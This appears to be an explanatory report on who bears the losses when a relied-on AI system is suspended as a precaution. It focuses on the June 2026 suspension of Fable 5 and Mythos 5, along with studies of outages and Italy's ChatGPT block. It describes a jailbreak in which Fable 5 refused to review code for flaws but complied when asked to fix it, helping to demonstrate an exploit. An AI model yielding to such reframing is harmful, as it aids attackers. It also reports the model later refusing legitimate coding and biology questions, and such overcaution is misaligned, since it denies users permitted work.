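# Who Bears the Losses When a Relied-On AI System Is Suspended as a Precaution

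## What losses does a suspension cause, and who could be made to pay them?

A precautionary suspension means switching off or withdrawing an AI system because it may be dangerous, before anyone has proven harm. Governments have long grounded aircraft, shut down nuclear reactors and recalled food on the same basis, investigating afterwards. Even a wise suspension costs money that someone has to pay.

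Losses from an AI suspension can spread very quickly because many customers rent access to the same model. A small number of companies build the most capable models, which are large programs that write text, read documents and operate other software. Some developers release a complete model for anyone to download, and a business that runs its own copy can keep using it whatever the developer later decides. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of who does what in AI supply chains, gives EleutherAI and the Allen Institute for AI as examples. Other developers only rent out access, so the customer sends each request over the internet to a model on somebody else's computers. If the developer suspends that model, every customer can lose access at the same moment. One developer, Anthropic, reportedly had 300,000 or more business customers (Fortune, 2026).

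### What counts as a precautionary suspension

A government can order a suspension. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a US directive of 12 June 2026 barred foreign nationals from two of the company's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both for every customer in order to comply. American customers, whom the order did not name, therefore lost the models because of how Anthropic complied.

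A developer can also suspend a model on its own initiative. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a small-scale example. During limited internal use, a model built for long-running tasks failed in ways that the company's tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and closer monitoring, and then restored limited access. The pause inconvenienced OpenAI's own staff, and it would have inconvenienced customers too if the model had been on sale.

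A supplier further up the chain can also force a suspension, most obviously a cloud platform, which rents out the computers on which models run. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's Ministry of Defense. Smith (2025) told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company was still investigating press reports of mass surveillance of civilians and had already found evidence for parts of them. Microsoft was worried about what the customer was doing, and nobody alleged a fault in the AI, so the case is an imperfect example of a precaution against a dangerous system. But it shows that a platform can cut a customer off before finishing its own inquiry.

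Many interruptions fall outside the definition, including ordinary breakdowns, which are accidents, and commercial cut-offs, which are business decisions. *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (Moon, 2026) reported that OpenAI planned to end access to its models for Cursor, a maker of coding software, on 12 November 2026 because of an acquisition by SpaceXAI. Customers may lose just as much in such a case, but nobody is weighing their loss against a possible danger. A developer that holds back an unreleased model, as CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* described in the case of GPT-6.1 Astra, may give up revenue, but no customer relies on the model yet.

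### The chain, and what each party can lose

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) treats the AI industry as a network of organisations. Suppliers are upstream of the organisations that use their inputs, and a supplier's actions can affect everyone downstream, including end users. The paper uses more than 13,000 public documents to trace relationships among about 9,700 organisations. Its concern with chokepoints applies directly to suspensions, because a local shock can spread widely when many firms depend on a few suppliers.

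The developer, the company that builds the model and usually sells access to it, loses revenue while the model is off and may owe refunds. Customers who move to a rival during the suspension may not return. Many of the developer's costs, such as salaries and computer rental, continue.

Cloud platforms rent developers the computing power to train and run their models, and some also sell access to those models. When a model is suspended, a platform can lose its share of those sales and the rent on machines left idle. Cen and colleagues point out that one firm often has several roles at once, for instance as a cloud provider that also trains models. Such a firm might lose rent from the suspended model's developer but gain customers for its own models.

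The next party is the deployer, a business or public body that uses the model in its own work or builds it into a product. The term can mislead readers who turn to the law, because its meaning varies. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) reserves "deployer" for an intermediary that adapts a model to some purpose, and calls a bank that then works with the result a "user". The EU's AI Act calls the bank a deployer and the developer a "provider". The broad sense, which covers both the intermediary and the bank, suits a discussion of losses better because both have built something on a model they do not control.

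Deployers have the longest list of possible losses. They may have prepaid for a service they are not getting. They have also spent money connecting the model to their own records and software, writing instructions for it, testing it and training staff. Some also adapt the model itself. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes two firms that adjusted OpenAI's models with their own legal data, and notes that in such arrangements the upstream company supplies the computing infrastructure as well as the base model. A suspension can therefore cut off the adapted model along with the original, although the customer still has its data.

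A suspension also causes lost profit, from work the deployer cannot do or does more slowly, and the cost of switching to a fallback, which means another model, other software or human staff able to take over. Switching costs more when the supplier has bundled its model with developer tools and other features, which *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* identifies as a source of lock-in. Lawyers use the term consequential loss for loss that follows from being without the service, such as lost profit, as distinct from the price paid for it. The distinction matters because a refund covers only the price.

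A user is a person who works with the system directly or through a deployer's product. Users can lose subscription money, half-finished work and, if they are self-employed, earnings. Deployers also serve people who may never have used the system or known of it, such as a patient waiting for a scan report or a tenant waiting for a decision on housing benefit. Reed and colleagues call such a person a "recipient". Recipients mostly lose a service or receive it late. These losses are hard to put a price on, and recipients usually have no contract with the developer.

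Reed and colleagues observe that developers know their models' weaknesses but not how customers will use them, while users understand their own use but may not know the weaknesses. They are writing about responsibility for harm, but the same gap affects suspensions. A developer deciding whether to suspend a system can judge the danger better than its customers can, but has only a rough idea of what they stand to lose.

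### An invented example

The firm in this example and all its figures are invented. It handles claims for insurance companies. A model reads the accident reports and repair bills, compares them with the policy and drafts a decision, which an employee approves or corrects. The firm pays the developer $60,000 a month to use the model.

The model is suspended as a precaution for 18 days. (The real suspension of Fable 5 lasted about as long. It began on 12 June 2026 and was over by 1 July, when Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that access had returned.) The employees work through the files by hand, which is slower, and the firm earns $20,000 a day less profit than normal, or $360,000 less over the 18 days. It also spends $90,000 on switching: trying out another model, rewriting its instructions and retraining staff. This brings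 the total loss to $450,000.

The entire $450,000 is consequential loss. The daily figure assumes that the firm keeps paying the monthly fee, so a refund for 18 days of a 30-day month would recover $36,000, or 8 percent of the loss. The $450,000 also excludes harm to other people. A family with a damaged roof waits longer for its money. The insurance companies that hired the firm have angry policyholders, and if their contracts with the firm include penalties for late claims, they may also bill the firm.

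The firm loses the same amount whoever decided to suspend the system, but that decision affects whom it might seek compensation from. If a government ordered the suspension, the firm can seek compensation from the state and perhaps from the developer. If the developer suspended the system voluntarily, there is no order to challenge. If a cloud platform forced the suspension, the firm may have no contract with the company responsible.

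### Where the loss stays, and what can move it

If nothing shifts the loss, the claims-handling firm bears the $450,000. Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr., later a justice of the US Supreme Court, wrote in Lecture III of *The Common Law* (1881) that the general principle is that "loss from accident must lie where it falls". He rejected the alternative of having the state act as a mutual insurance company and spread the burden of each citizen's mishaps among everyone. State action is slow and expensive, he argued, and should not disturb the existing position without some clear benefit. If people wanted universal insurance, he thought private business could supply it more cheaply.

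Holmes had accidents in mind, such as a runaway horse or a stick that strikes a bystander. A suspension is a deliberate decision, and whoever makes it knows that customers will suffer. The firm therefore has a better argument for payment than the victim of a runaway horse would have, but it still needs a way to shift the loss to someone else, and there are four.

- Law can move a loss, by obliging the state to pay for property that it takes or burdens, or by making a party who acted wrongfully pay damages.
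- A contract can move it, if supplier and customer agreed beforehand who would bear the cost of an interruption.
- An insurance policy moves it to an insurer, which has accepted a premium in return for covering that kind of event.
- A compensation fund, which is money set aside by law or by an industry, can pay people who suffer a defined kind of loss, usually without proof of fault.

When a loss is shifted, someone still bears it. An insurer recovers its payouts through premiums, a government through taxes, and a developer that compensates its customers will try to recover the money through its prices. The four routes differ in who ultimately contributes and in how much delay and legal expense come first.

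Most of the public argument about who pays for losses from AI concerns the harm that a running system does to somebody. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* explains how responsibility for such harm might be divided among the model maker, the cloud provider, the company that customised the system and the user who gave it a task. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, examines liability, insurance and pooled funds as ways to compensate injured third parties, and expressly sets apart the losses that developers and deployers bear themselves. A firm would turn to the same tools after a suspension, but whether they work when the loss comes from the system's absence, and nothing has malfunctioned, is a separate question.

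### Two ways to be wrong

Whoever decides whether to suspend an AI system must do so without knowing whether the danger is real, and may switch off a safe system or leave a dangerous one running. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, calls the general version of this problem that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". AI develops quickly, but evidence about its risks emerges slowly. Acting too early can entrench ineffective measures, while waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious harm.

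The losses from a suspension are easier to see than the benefits. After a needless suspension, the people harmed know who they are and can add up their losses. When a suspension prevents a disaster, nobody can identify the people it saved, and sceptics can always say that the disaster would not have happened anyway.

A suspension is mistaken if the system later proves not to have posed the danger feared. A mistaken suspension can affect just one customer. The OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026) records that automated safeguards wrongly shut more than 60 accounts at Belo, an Argentine financial technology firm, and cut employees off from workflows and data. A suspension is unlawful if somebody ordered it without legal power or proper procedure, whether or not the danger was real. A suspension can be mistaken, unlawful or both.

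A mistaken suspension can still be a sensible decision. Suppose that 1,000 firms like the invented one depend on the same model, and that an 18-day suspension costs them $450 million in total. Suppose also that the feared danger, if real, would do $9 billion of damage, all of which the suspension would prevent. The suspension is then worth its cost if the chance that the danger is real exceeds 5 percent, since 5 percent of $9 billion is $450 million. If the chance is just above 5 percent, suspending is sensible, but the system will turn out to have been safe about nineteen times out of twenty. A rule that punished every mistaken suspension would therefore punish many sensible decisions.

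That sum includes everyone's losses, but the person who decides may feel only some of them, which could tilt the decision in either direction. Compensating those who lose money creates moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay for the loss. If the claims-handling firm knew that the state would cover its $450,000 loss, it would have less reason to keep a second model tested and ready. A developer whose lost revenue the state covered would have less reason to look for dangerous flaws before selling a model. But if nobody compensates the firm, it bears its whole loss from a precaution that it had no say in and that protects many people besides its customers.

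## What happened to the losses when Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were withdrawn in June 2026?

Most losses from the June 2026 suspension seem to have stayed with whoever first suffered them. Anthropic gave its subscribers extra days of use and reportedly offered some refunds. Businesses that lost work or profit appear to have absorbed those losses. The sums were probably modest, largely because the two models were new.

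### From launch to return

Anthropic released both models on 9 June. They share one underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so the company offered it only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding weaknesses in important software before attackers do. Fable 5 went on general sale with stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests that appear to seek help with a cyberattack.

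Businesses paid $10 per million tokens (short pieces of text) they sent to Fable 5 and $50 per million it produced, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model*. That was double the price of Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had launched in late May. People on paid subscription plans could use Fable 5 at no extra cost until 22 June, after which they would have to buy credits.

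The government's directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It was an export control, which governments normally use to keep sensitive goods and technology out of foreign hands. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) identifies it as an "is informed" letter from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which lets the bureau restrict one company without writing a general rule.

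The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic shut out all users because it had no reliable way to check their nationality in real time. The market research firm Forrester argued in *Total Recall* that a developer able to make such checks could have kept its American customers connected, if its business customers could also screen their own users. Forrester doubted that this would be easy, particularly for partners that host or resell the model.

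Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. By Monday, more than 100 cybersecurity experts had asked the government to reverse the order, according to *Anthropic crisis talks with Commerce over Fable 5 ban* (Stan, 2026).

The Commerce Department first eased the controls on 26 June, when it allowed Mythos 5 to return for a limited set of American organisations, which Bove put at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 stayed off. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) noted that the department's letter mentioned no change for that model. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July. Some websites reported an earlier end to the outage. Enterprise DNA (2026), for example, dated it to around 18 June, which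 Anthropic's statements rule out.

The US government attached conditions when it lifted its restrictions on the models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

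### How dangerous was the bypass?

The government feared that hostile users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards, known as jailbreaking, and use the model to attack computer systems. Its concern followed a report by Amazon researchers, whose prompts had led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Security researcher Katie Moussouris, cited by Forrester, said that Fable 5 refused to review some code for security problems but complied when asked to fix it, and that the rest of the method took several manual steps.

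Anthropic responded by testing weaker models. It found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of the exploit. If those results are right, an attacker could have gotten the same help from models that stayed on sale, and switching off Fable 5 removed very little danger.

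These tests have limits. Anthropic ran them itself and had a great deal of money at stake. They also measured what Amazon's researchers had obtained, whereas a government thinking about foreign intelligence services may worry more about what a determined attacker could obtain next. Anthropic answered that the bypass was narrow. The company had set its classifiers to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and the bypass reached only into that margin. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a whole range of harmful abilities, but Anthropic had conceded on 12 June that someone probably would eventually.

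Some outside observers took the danger more seriously. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* had found Fable 5 far more impressive than its rivals and thought it plausible that the model was better at finding and exploiting security flaws, which would make any bypass more worrying. *Who pulls the plug* (2026), from the law firm Mishcon de Reya, saw a contradiction in Anthropic describing models of this class as potentially very helpful to malicious people and then arguing that a jailbreak of one gave them nothing new. The two positions can be reconciled if the model's full abilities are exceptional but this particular bypass exposed only ordinary ones, which is roughly what Anthropic maintained.

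Officials made less of their case in public. The directive gave no details of the concern, and Anthropic said on 12 June that it had received only verbal evidence of the bypass. According to FutureSearch, David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to President Trump, said the next day that the company had "refused to fix" the problem but could easily do so. The Pentagon had earlier labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Mishcon de Reya noted that a federal judge had found that the government's measures in that dispute looked like punishment. This history gives some reason to question the motive for the June order, but does not establish that the order was improper.

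The suspension looks mistaken, because the public evidence indicates that the bypass added little to what attackers could already do. The models' return does not settle the question, since Anthropic changed the safeguards first and officials can argue that the danger was real until then. Anthropic reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had examined both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. That assessment is hard to reconcile with an emergency, unless officials had undisclosed evidence.

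### What subscribers lost and got back

Anthropic had promised its paying subscribers 14 days of Fable 5 at no extra cost, from 9 to 22 June, but they got less than four. When the model returned on 1 July, the company offered included use until 7 July, for up to half of a subscriber's weekly usage limit. That made 11 days, counting the four calendar days in June, and TweakTown's *Anthropic brings Fable 5 back, but customers get fewer free days* pointed out the shortfall. After complaints, Anthropic extended the period to 12 July, hours before the cut-off, according to Android Authority's *Claude Fable 5 promotion extended after backlash over early cutoff* (2026). The offer eventually ended on 19 July.

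By then the total had reached 23 calendar days, so a subscriber who stayed throughout gained more days than they lost. But extra days in July did not help anyone who had needed the model for a June deadline, and subscribers who had left in the meantime got none.

The refund terms are less certain. Tech Jack Solutions' *AI Models News* (2026), citing Forbes, reported that Anthropic was offering prorated refunds to people who had upgraded their plans between 9 and 14 June, if they cancelled by 20 June. No notice from Anthropic confirming these terms has turned up, and neither of its two statements mentions refunds. Anthropic tells customers on its support site that payments are ordinarily non-refundable, except where its consumer terms or the law provide otherwise, or in cases of fraud. Tech Jack Solutions noted that the reported offer conflicts with this rule and advised readers to check with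 Anthropic before counting on a refund.

If the reports are accurate, subscribers had to decide by 20 June whether to cancel for a refund, when nobody outside the talks knew how long the suspension would last. On 18 June, FutureSearch's central forecast was that Fable 5 would return on 22 July, with a realistic chance that it would stay off into the following January. Subscribers who cancelled got money back but lost the other Claude models on their plan, and those who waited past the deadline lost the refund.

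In July Anthropic also gave Pro subscribers $100 in credits each and Team plans $100 per standard seat, up to $2,500 per organisation. In *Claude Fable 5 one-time free credits promotion* (2026), the company described the credits as a way to ease the change from included use to pay-as-you-go, so they were not compensation for the suspension. Anyone who held a plan on 19 July could claim the full amount, even if they had joined only the week before, but customers who had lost access in June and cancelled could claim nothing.

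### Businesses and cloud platforms

Businesses usually use a model through an API, which lets their own software send requests to it. They pay by the token, so charges for Fable 5 stopped when it was withdrawn, and there was little to refund. Nearly all of these customers' losses were consequential losses.

If a program names Fable 5 in every request, the requests fail until somebody changes the name to that of another model. The change takes minutes, but models behave differently, so a careful firm will want to test the new one on its own material before trusting it. Forrester therefore advised companies to list every workflow that depends on a single named model and to test fallbacks in advance. A company may also depend on Fable 5 without knowing it, because one of its software suppliers has built the model into a product.

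Forrester thought the withdrawal was unlikely to have done substantial harm to business teams. Many organisations had access for testing, but most had not yet built Fable 5 into their products and services. This was an analyst's judgement and was not based on a survey. It is consistent with the timing, since few large companies connect a new model to anything important within three days.

Some burdens outlasted the suspension. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig told developers and their customers to consider whether they now needed internal controls based on AI users' nationality. A company with foreign staff might have to collect citizenship details, decide who may see them and block some employees from a tool that their colleagues use. Customers outside the United States faced a broader problem because they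 had no say in a decision by the US government. Mishcon de Reya warned that most contracts with AI providers broadly allow suspension for regulatory compliance, which leaves it unclear what a customer could recover.

The partners in Project Glasswing lost their strongest tool for finding vulnerabilities when Mythos 5 was withdrawn. According to Wingrove and Metz, about 200 firms had access to Mythos through the programme in early June, including Apple, Cisco and Nvidia. The Next Web reported that the programme had found more than 10,000 possible vulnerabilities of high or critical severity since April. American organisations on the approved list waited two weeks for access, and on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating access for the rest, including its partners abroad. The public bore some of the loss, because vulnerabilities can't be repaired until someone finds them. A full assessment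 of whether the suspension made people safer would have to subtract this loss.

Cloud platforms also lost sales. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Fable 5 to their own customers, and they got it back slightly later than Anthropic's direct customers did. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* records only that cloud access followed "soon after" 1 July. Amazon's own researchers had written the report that led to the order, and its cloud business then lost a product. But the platforms sell many other models, including other versions of Claude, so they kept the customers who switched to one of those.

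### What the suspension cost Anthropic

No figure for Anthropic's lost sales has turned up, but its total revenue indicates the possible scale. Barchart's *Anthropic's IPO* cites a Bloomberg report that preliminary revenue for the second quarter of 2026 exceeded $11.5 billion, an average of about $126 million a day. At that rate, the company would have taken in about $2.3 billion over the 18 full days from 13 to 30 June, and each 1 percent of that revenue lost to the suspension would come to about $23 million. This is a rough guide, because revenue was growing quickly and the daily figure for June was probably above the average.

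Several things kept the percentage down. Subscribers were not due to start paying extra for Fable 5 until 23 June, so Anthropic lost no credit sales to them in the first ten of the 18 days. Business customers who moved the same work to Opus 4.8 still paid Anthropic, although at half the price per token. FutureSearch noted that Claude Code, Anthropic's fast-growing programming product, ran on the Opus and Sonnet models, which the order did not affect. Anthropic's rival OpenAI limited the release of its new GPT-5.6 under pressure from the administration, Wingrove and Metz reported, which made it harder for customers to leave Anthropic for something better.

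Anthropic took on some of its customers' loss by extending included use to 19 July, since subscribers would otherwise have needed credits for that time. How much this added to Anthropic's own losses depends on how many of them would have paid.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time. When it blocks a request, the user receives a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead. The company acknowledged that the new classifier blocks more harmless requests than before during ordinary programming and debugging. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that, after the return, some users complained that coding tasks had become more restricted and that the model would not answer basic biology questions. Users therefore continued to bear part of the loss after the suspension ended, because the product refused more of their legitimate work.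 Anthropic said it would refine the classifier, but this is a large loss to users for closing a bypass that, by the company's own account, had exposed only routine defensive work.

Investors faced a risk that is harder to measure. Anthropic had filed confidentially to go public only weeks before the order. FutureSearch compared its forecasts from before the suspension with those it made on 18 June. Its central estimate of Anthropic's annual revenue rate in May 2027 stayed at $93 billion. The low end of its range for the company's market value 90 days after listing fell from $750 billion to $627 billion, then recovered to about $720 billion once the government lifted the controls. These are one forecaster's estimates, so the $123 billion drop was not an actual loss. A delayed listing was the more concrete danger, but it did not happen. Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November, about four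 weeks earlier than the June forecast had expected.

Anthropic told investors in its share prospectus that the government could take similar action again and that such measures could seriously harm its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), a Reuters report. The company also warned of material revenue losses, but in the passages Reuters quoted, that warning concerned the government's actions in February, when the president ordered federal agencies to stop using its models. The report gives no figure for losses from the June suspension.

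### What the government paid and received

The government's visible losses were small. Officials spent two and a half weeks negotiating, and government researchers tested the safeguards. Federal agencies that used Mythos 5 lost access along with everyone else. The Department of Defense had less to lose because, as Fortune reported, it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models before the order.

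In return, Anthropic made new commitments to the government. It promised expanded early access to its most capable models, staff to work alongside government testers, prompt reports of serious jailbreaks, and a "significant compute allocation" for government research, meaning free or reserved time on its computers. Some of this built on nearly two years of cooperation. The rest will cost Anthropic money for as long as the arrangement lasts, and it may prevent a future suspension if testers find problems before a model goes on sale.

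Neither of Anthropic's statements describes any government payment to the company or its customers. No claim for compensation appears in those statements, the Reuters report on the prospectus or *Fable's Return and Fallout*, though one could still exist. It is a separate legal question whether such an order could count as a taking of property, for which the US Constitution requires payment.

### Why the losses were limited, and what a year of use would change

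Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but most of them simply had access to it. They had done without it the week before and could go back to whatever they had used then. The price also discouraged heavy use. Anyone who had already moved work to Fable 5 could fall back on Opus 4.8 from the same supplier, often under the same contract.

The invented claims-handling firm's loss would depend on how long it had used Fable 5. If it had started testing the model on 9 June, its existing system would still have been processing the claims on 12 June, and it would have lost a few days of staff time, worth perhaps several thousand dollars. If it had relied on the model for a year, it could have lost the full $450,000. By then it might have cancelled its old software and moved its experienced staff to other work. Its instructions to the model would reflect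 a year of small corrections that might not suit a replacement, and its clients would have come to expect the faster service.

Other Claude models would still help in that case, but less. Opus 4.8 could read the same accident reports the next morning, but the firm would have to find out which kinds of claim the model handled badly. If the order had covered every model from the developer, the firm could not have switched to another Claude model at all.

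Refunds would also become harder to design. The reported offer in June relied on timing, because a person who upgraded in the days after the launch had quite possibly done so to get Fable 5. After a year, almost every subscriber would have joined outside any such window, and it would be hard to tell how much of a monthly fee had paid for one model among several. Anthropic could still partially refund everyone, but that would cost far more.

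## How large are the losses to those who depend on the system?

When people suddenly lose access to AI, the average losses researchers have measured are mostly modest, at around 6 percent of programmers' output or of small investors' share trading. Losses were much larger in a few kinds of work. Most of this evidence comes from outages lasting hours, or from a four-week block in Italy in 2023, when ChatGPT was four months old. Programmers rely on AI far more now, and no one has yet measured well how much they would lose if they went several weeks without it.

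### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority announced that OpenAI must stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It saw no legal basis for collecting so much of that data to train a model, and it opened an investigation. OpenAI cut off access to ChatGPT for everyone in the country and restored it on 28 April, after adding age checks and a way for people to object to the use of their data. The authority was worried about privacy rather than what the model could do, but users lost access as suddenly as they would have in a safety case.

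The block applied only in Italy, so researchers could compare Italians with similar people elsewhere who could still use ChatGPT. If output fell in Italy but not in France over the same days, the block was the most likely cause.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied Italy's block on ChatGPT using data on about 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared Italy with Austria and France, and reported that Italian output fell by around 50 percent for two business days and then recovered. That figure covers only releases, which are finished versions of a program that others can download, and only users who listed an employer or other organisation. On a typical day 2.4 percent of those users published a release, and the block lowered this by about 1.2 percentage points. Because releases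 are so rare, the estimate is very rough, with a margin of error that runs from a drop of about 10 percent to one of about 90 percent. Broader measures of activity did not change significantly.

Many Italians seem to have looked for a way around the block. Google searches for VPNs, which make a user appear to be in another country, jumped on the first working day. Use of hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals where users are, rose by about 9 percent over the week. Kreitmeir and Raschky thought developers had probably lost time finding these workarounds, which would explain the quick recovery.

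Their revised paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), replaced the first one and dropped the 50 percent result. It covers more than 36,000 users, adds Spain to the comparison, and spans four working days before the block and four after. Overall output did not change significantly, but users became less likely to close an issue (a logged bug or request). The average daily chance of closing one was 1.4 percent, and the block cut it by nearly half a percentage point. Less experienced users were about 10 percent more likely to produce something in the first two business days, perhaps because ChatGPT's faulty code had been slowing them down. GitHub Copilot, a specialised coding assistant, kept working in Italy throughout, so programmers had not lost all their AI help.

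Four days is a short time in software development. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks before, during and after the block. Italian users' output, measured by new projects, code changes and proposed changes, fell by 6.4 percent. The researchers attribute the difference from the earlier result to their longer window, which is plausible, since a programmer who loses help on Monday can still finish work that was nearly done. But they also found that novices gained the most output from having ChatGPT, and a longer window does not obviously explain why the two studies found opposite effects for beginners. Both studies cover only public projects, so they miss paid work on private company code.

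These averages also include people who never used ChatGPT and lost nothing. Neither team knew who the users were. If only a quarter of the Italian programmers had been using it, a 6.4 percent average loss would mean a loss of about 26 percent per user.

### What the Italian share prices measured

*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compares the stock returns of 228 listed Italian firms with those of 228 firms elsewhere in the EU and in the UK, matched by size, profitability and industry. It counts firms as exposed if they worked in information or professional services, where ChatGPT can help with more of the staff's tasks. Over the four weeks, exposed Italian firms' returns were about 9 percent lower than the comparison implied. Smaller and younger firms also suffered more, but the Italian market as a whole did not move significantly. VPNs probably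 helped these firms less than they helped GitHub users, because large companies often restrict VPNs on their networks.

Lost work can't explain most of that 9 percent. A firm worth 15 times its annual profit would lose only about half a percent of its value if it earned nothing for four weeks. Either investors feared something longer-lasting or the shares fell for an unrelated reason. Bertomeu and colleagues found no notable rebound in the two months after ChatGPT returned, and suggest that the block had damaged confidence in how Italy would regulate AI. They also checked whether exposed firms react more to any bad news about Italy, and found no such pattern when the country's credit outlook was downgraded in August 2022. If their reading is right, a suspension can cost firms a great deal by making another one seem likely.

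### Outages, and how reliance has grown

For the first few hours, an ordinary outage affects customers much as a precautionary suspension would. Cheng, Lin and Zhao studied eight ChatGPT outages during US trading hours in 2023, which lasted about two hours on average. Share trading fell significantly, according to SMU, the Singapore university where they did the work. Xiaoxue He found in *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* that small investors' trading volume fell by 5.6 percent during outages. This shows that people were using ChatGPT to trade, but an investor who waits two hours to buy a share may lose nothing or even gain.

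The most useful recent evidence comes from Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, a register of AI outages that includes 709 disruptions at 17 model developers between January 2025 and October 2026, each lasting between one hour and a day. Wu compared outages at Anthropic and OpenAI with activity on Ethereum, a public blockchain that records both new trading programs and the trades they make. On the day of an eight-hour outage, the number of traders releasing a new program fell by a third. It fell by a third again two days later, probably because the outage had also delayed programs at an earlier stage of writing. By the third day releases appeared to be above normal, so some of the work was delayed rather than lost. Over the four days the total was about 15 percent lower, with a margin of error from almost nothing to 31 percent. The effect was weaker on Base, a cheaper network.

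Programs that were already running mostly kept trading as usual. They act within milliseconds, and a language model takes seconds to respond, so they never use one while trading. Forced sales of borrowers' collateral did become rarer during outages, and Wu could not establish why. A firm that used AI to write its software still has the software when the model is suspended. The hypothetical claims-handling firm is worse off because it sends every accident report to the model, so its work slows down the same morning.

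Reliance has grown since the Italian block. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, found that experienced open-source developers took about 20 percent longer on tasks with the AI tools of early 2025. On that evidence, a suspension at the time would have sped them up. When METR began a new experiment in August 2025, a growing number of developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and METR now considers the new results unreliable because so many refused. Their refusal indicates that they expect a loss from working without AI, though it doesn't measure one.

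In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) use data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers to estimate that successive AI tools, up to agents that work on their own, have raised the number of code changes by 180 percent but releases by only 30 percent. If developers who lost these tools went back to their old pace, set here at 100, code changes would fall by 64 percent (from 280 to 100) and releases by 23 percent (from 130 to 100). The fall in releases is closer to what customers would notice. Both drops are far larger than the 6.4 percent measured in Italy, but nobody has tested at this scale whether developers would return to their old pace.

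Some claimed losses are much larger. NDTV's *Brief Claude AI Outage Led To "90% Productivity Drop In Silicon Valley"* takes its headline figure from a startup founder's remark about one outage, not from a measurement. Disruptions have become more common. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* (2026) reports that four major AI apps had 51 days of heavy disruption in the first quarter of 2026, up from six a year earlier, and that Claude accounted for 39 of them.

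### How quickly can a substitute take over?

A customer with a tested second model may lose an hour, but without one, its staff must do the work until a replacement is ready. Wu found that the number of new trading programs on Ethereum fell by about a third during hours when OpenAI's services were down, which suggests that many programmers do not switch models within hours even when competing ones are available. However, Wu could not see which traders used OpenAI or whether any of them changed supplier.

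Whether staff can take over depends partly on how using AI has affected their skills, and the evidence on this conflicts. *AIDA* cites a study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond in which customer-support workers who had used an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace when it went down. They seem to have learned from it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports experiments with 1,222 people on arithmetic and reading, in which those who had AI help and then lost it did worse, and gave up more often, than people who had never had it. Another randomised experiment, *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), found no harm after the AI was removed, and small gains among less educated participants.

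The type of work may explain some of this, since a support worker can memorise a good answer but a person doing arithmetic has to solve each new problem. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review, points out that a drop in performance straight after losing the tool may reflect annoyance or adjustment rather than lost skill. If so, it should fade within days. None of these experiments tests the case a deployer should worry about most, which is staff who have left a task to AI for a year.

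### Why losses do not grow in step with time

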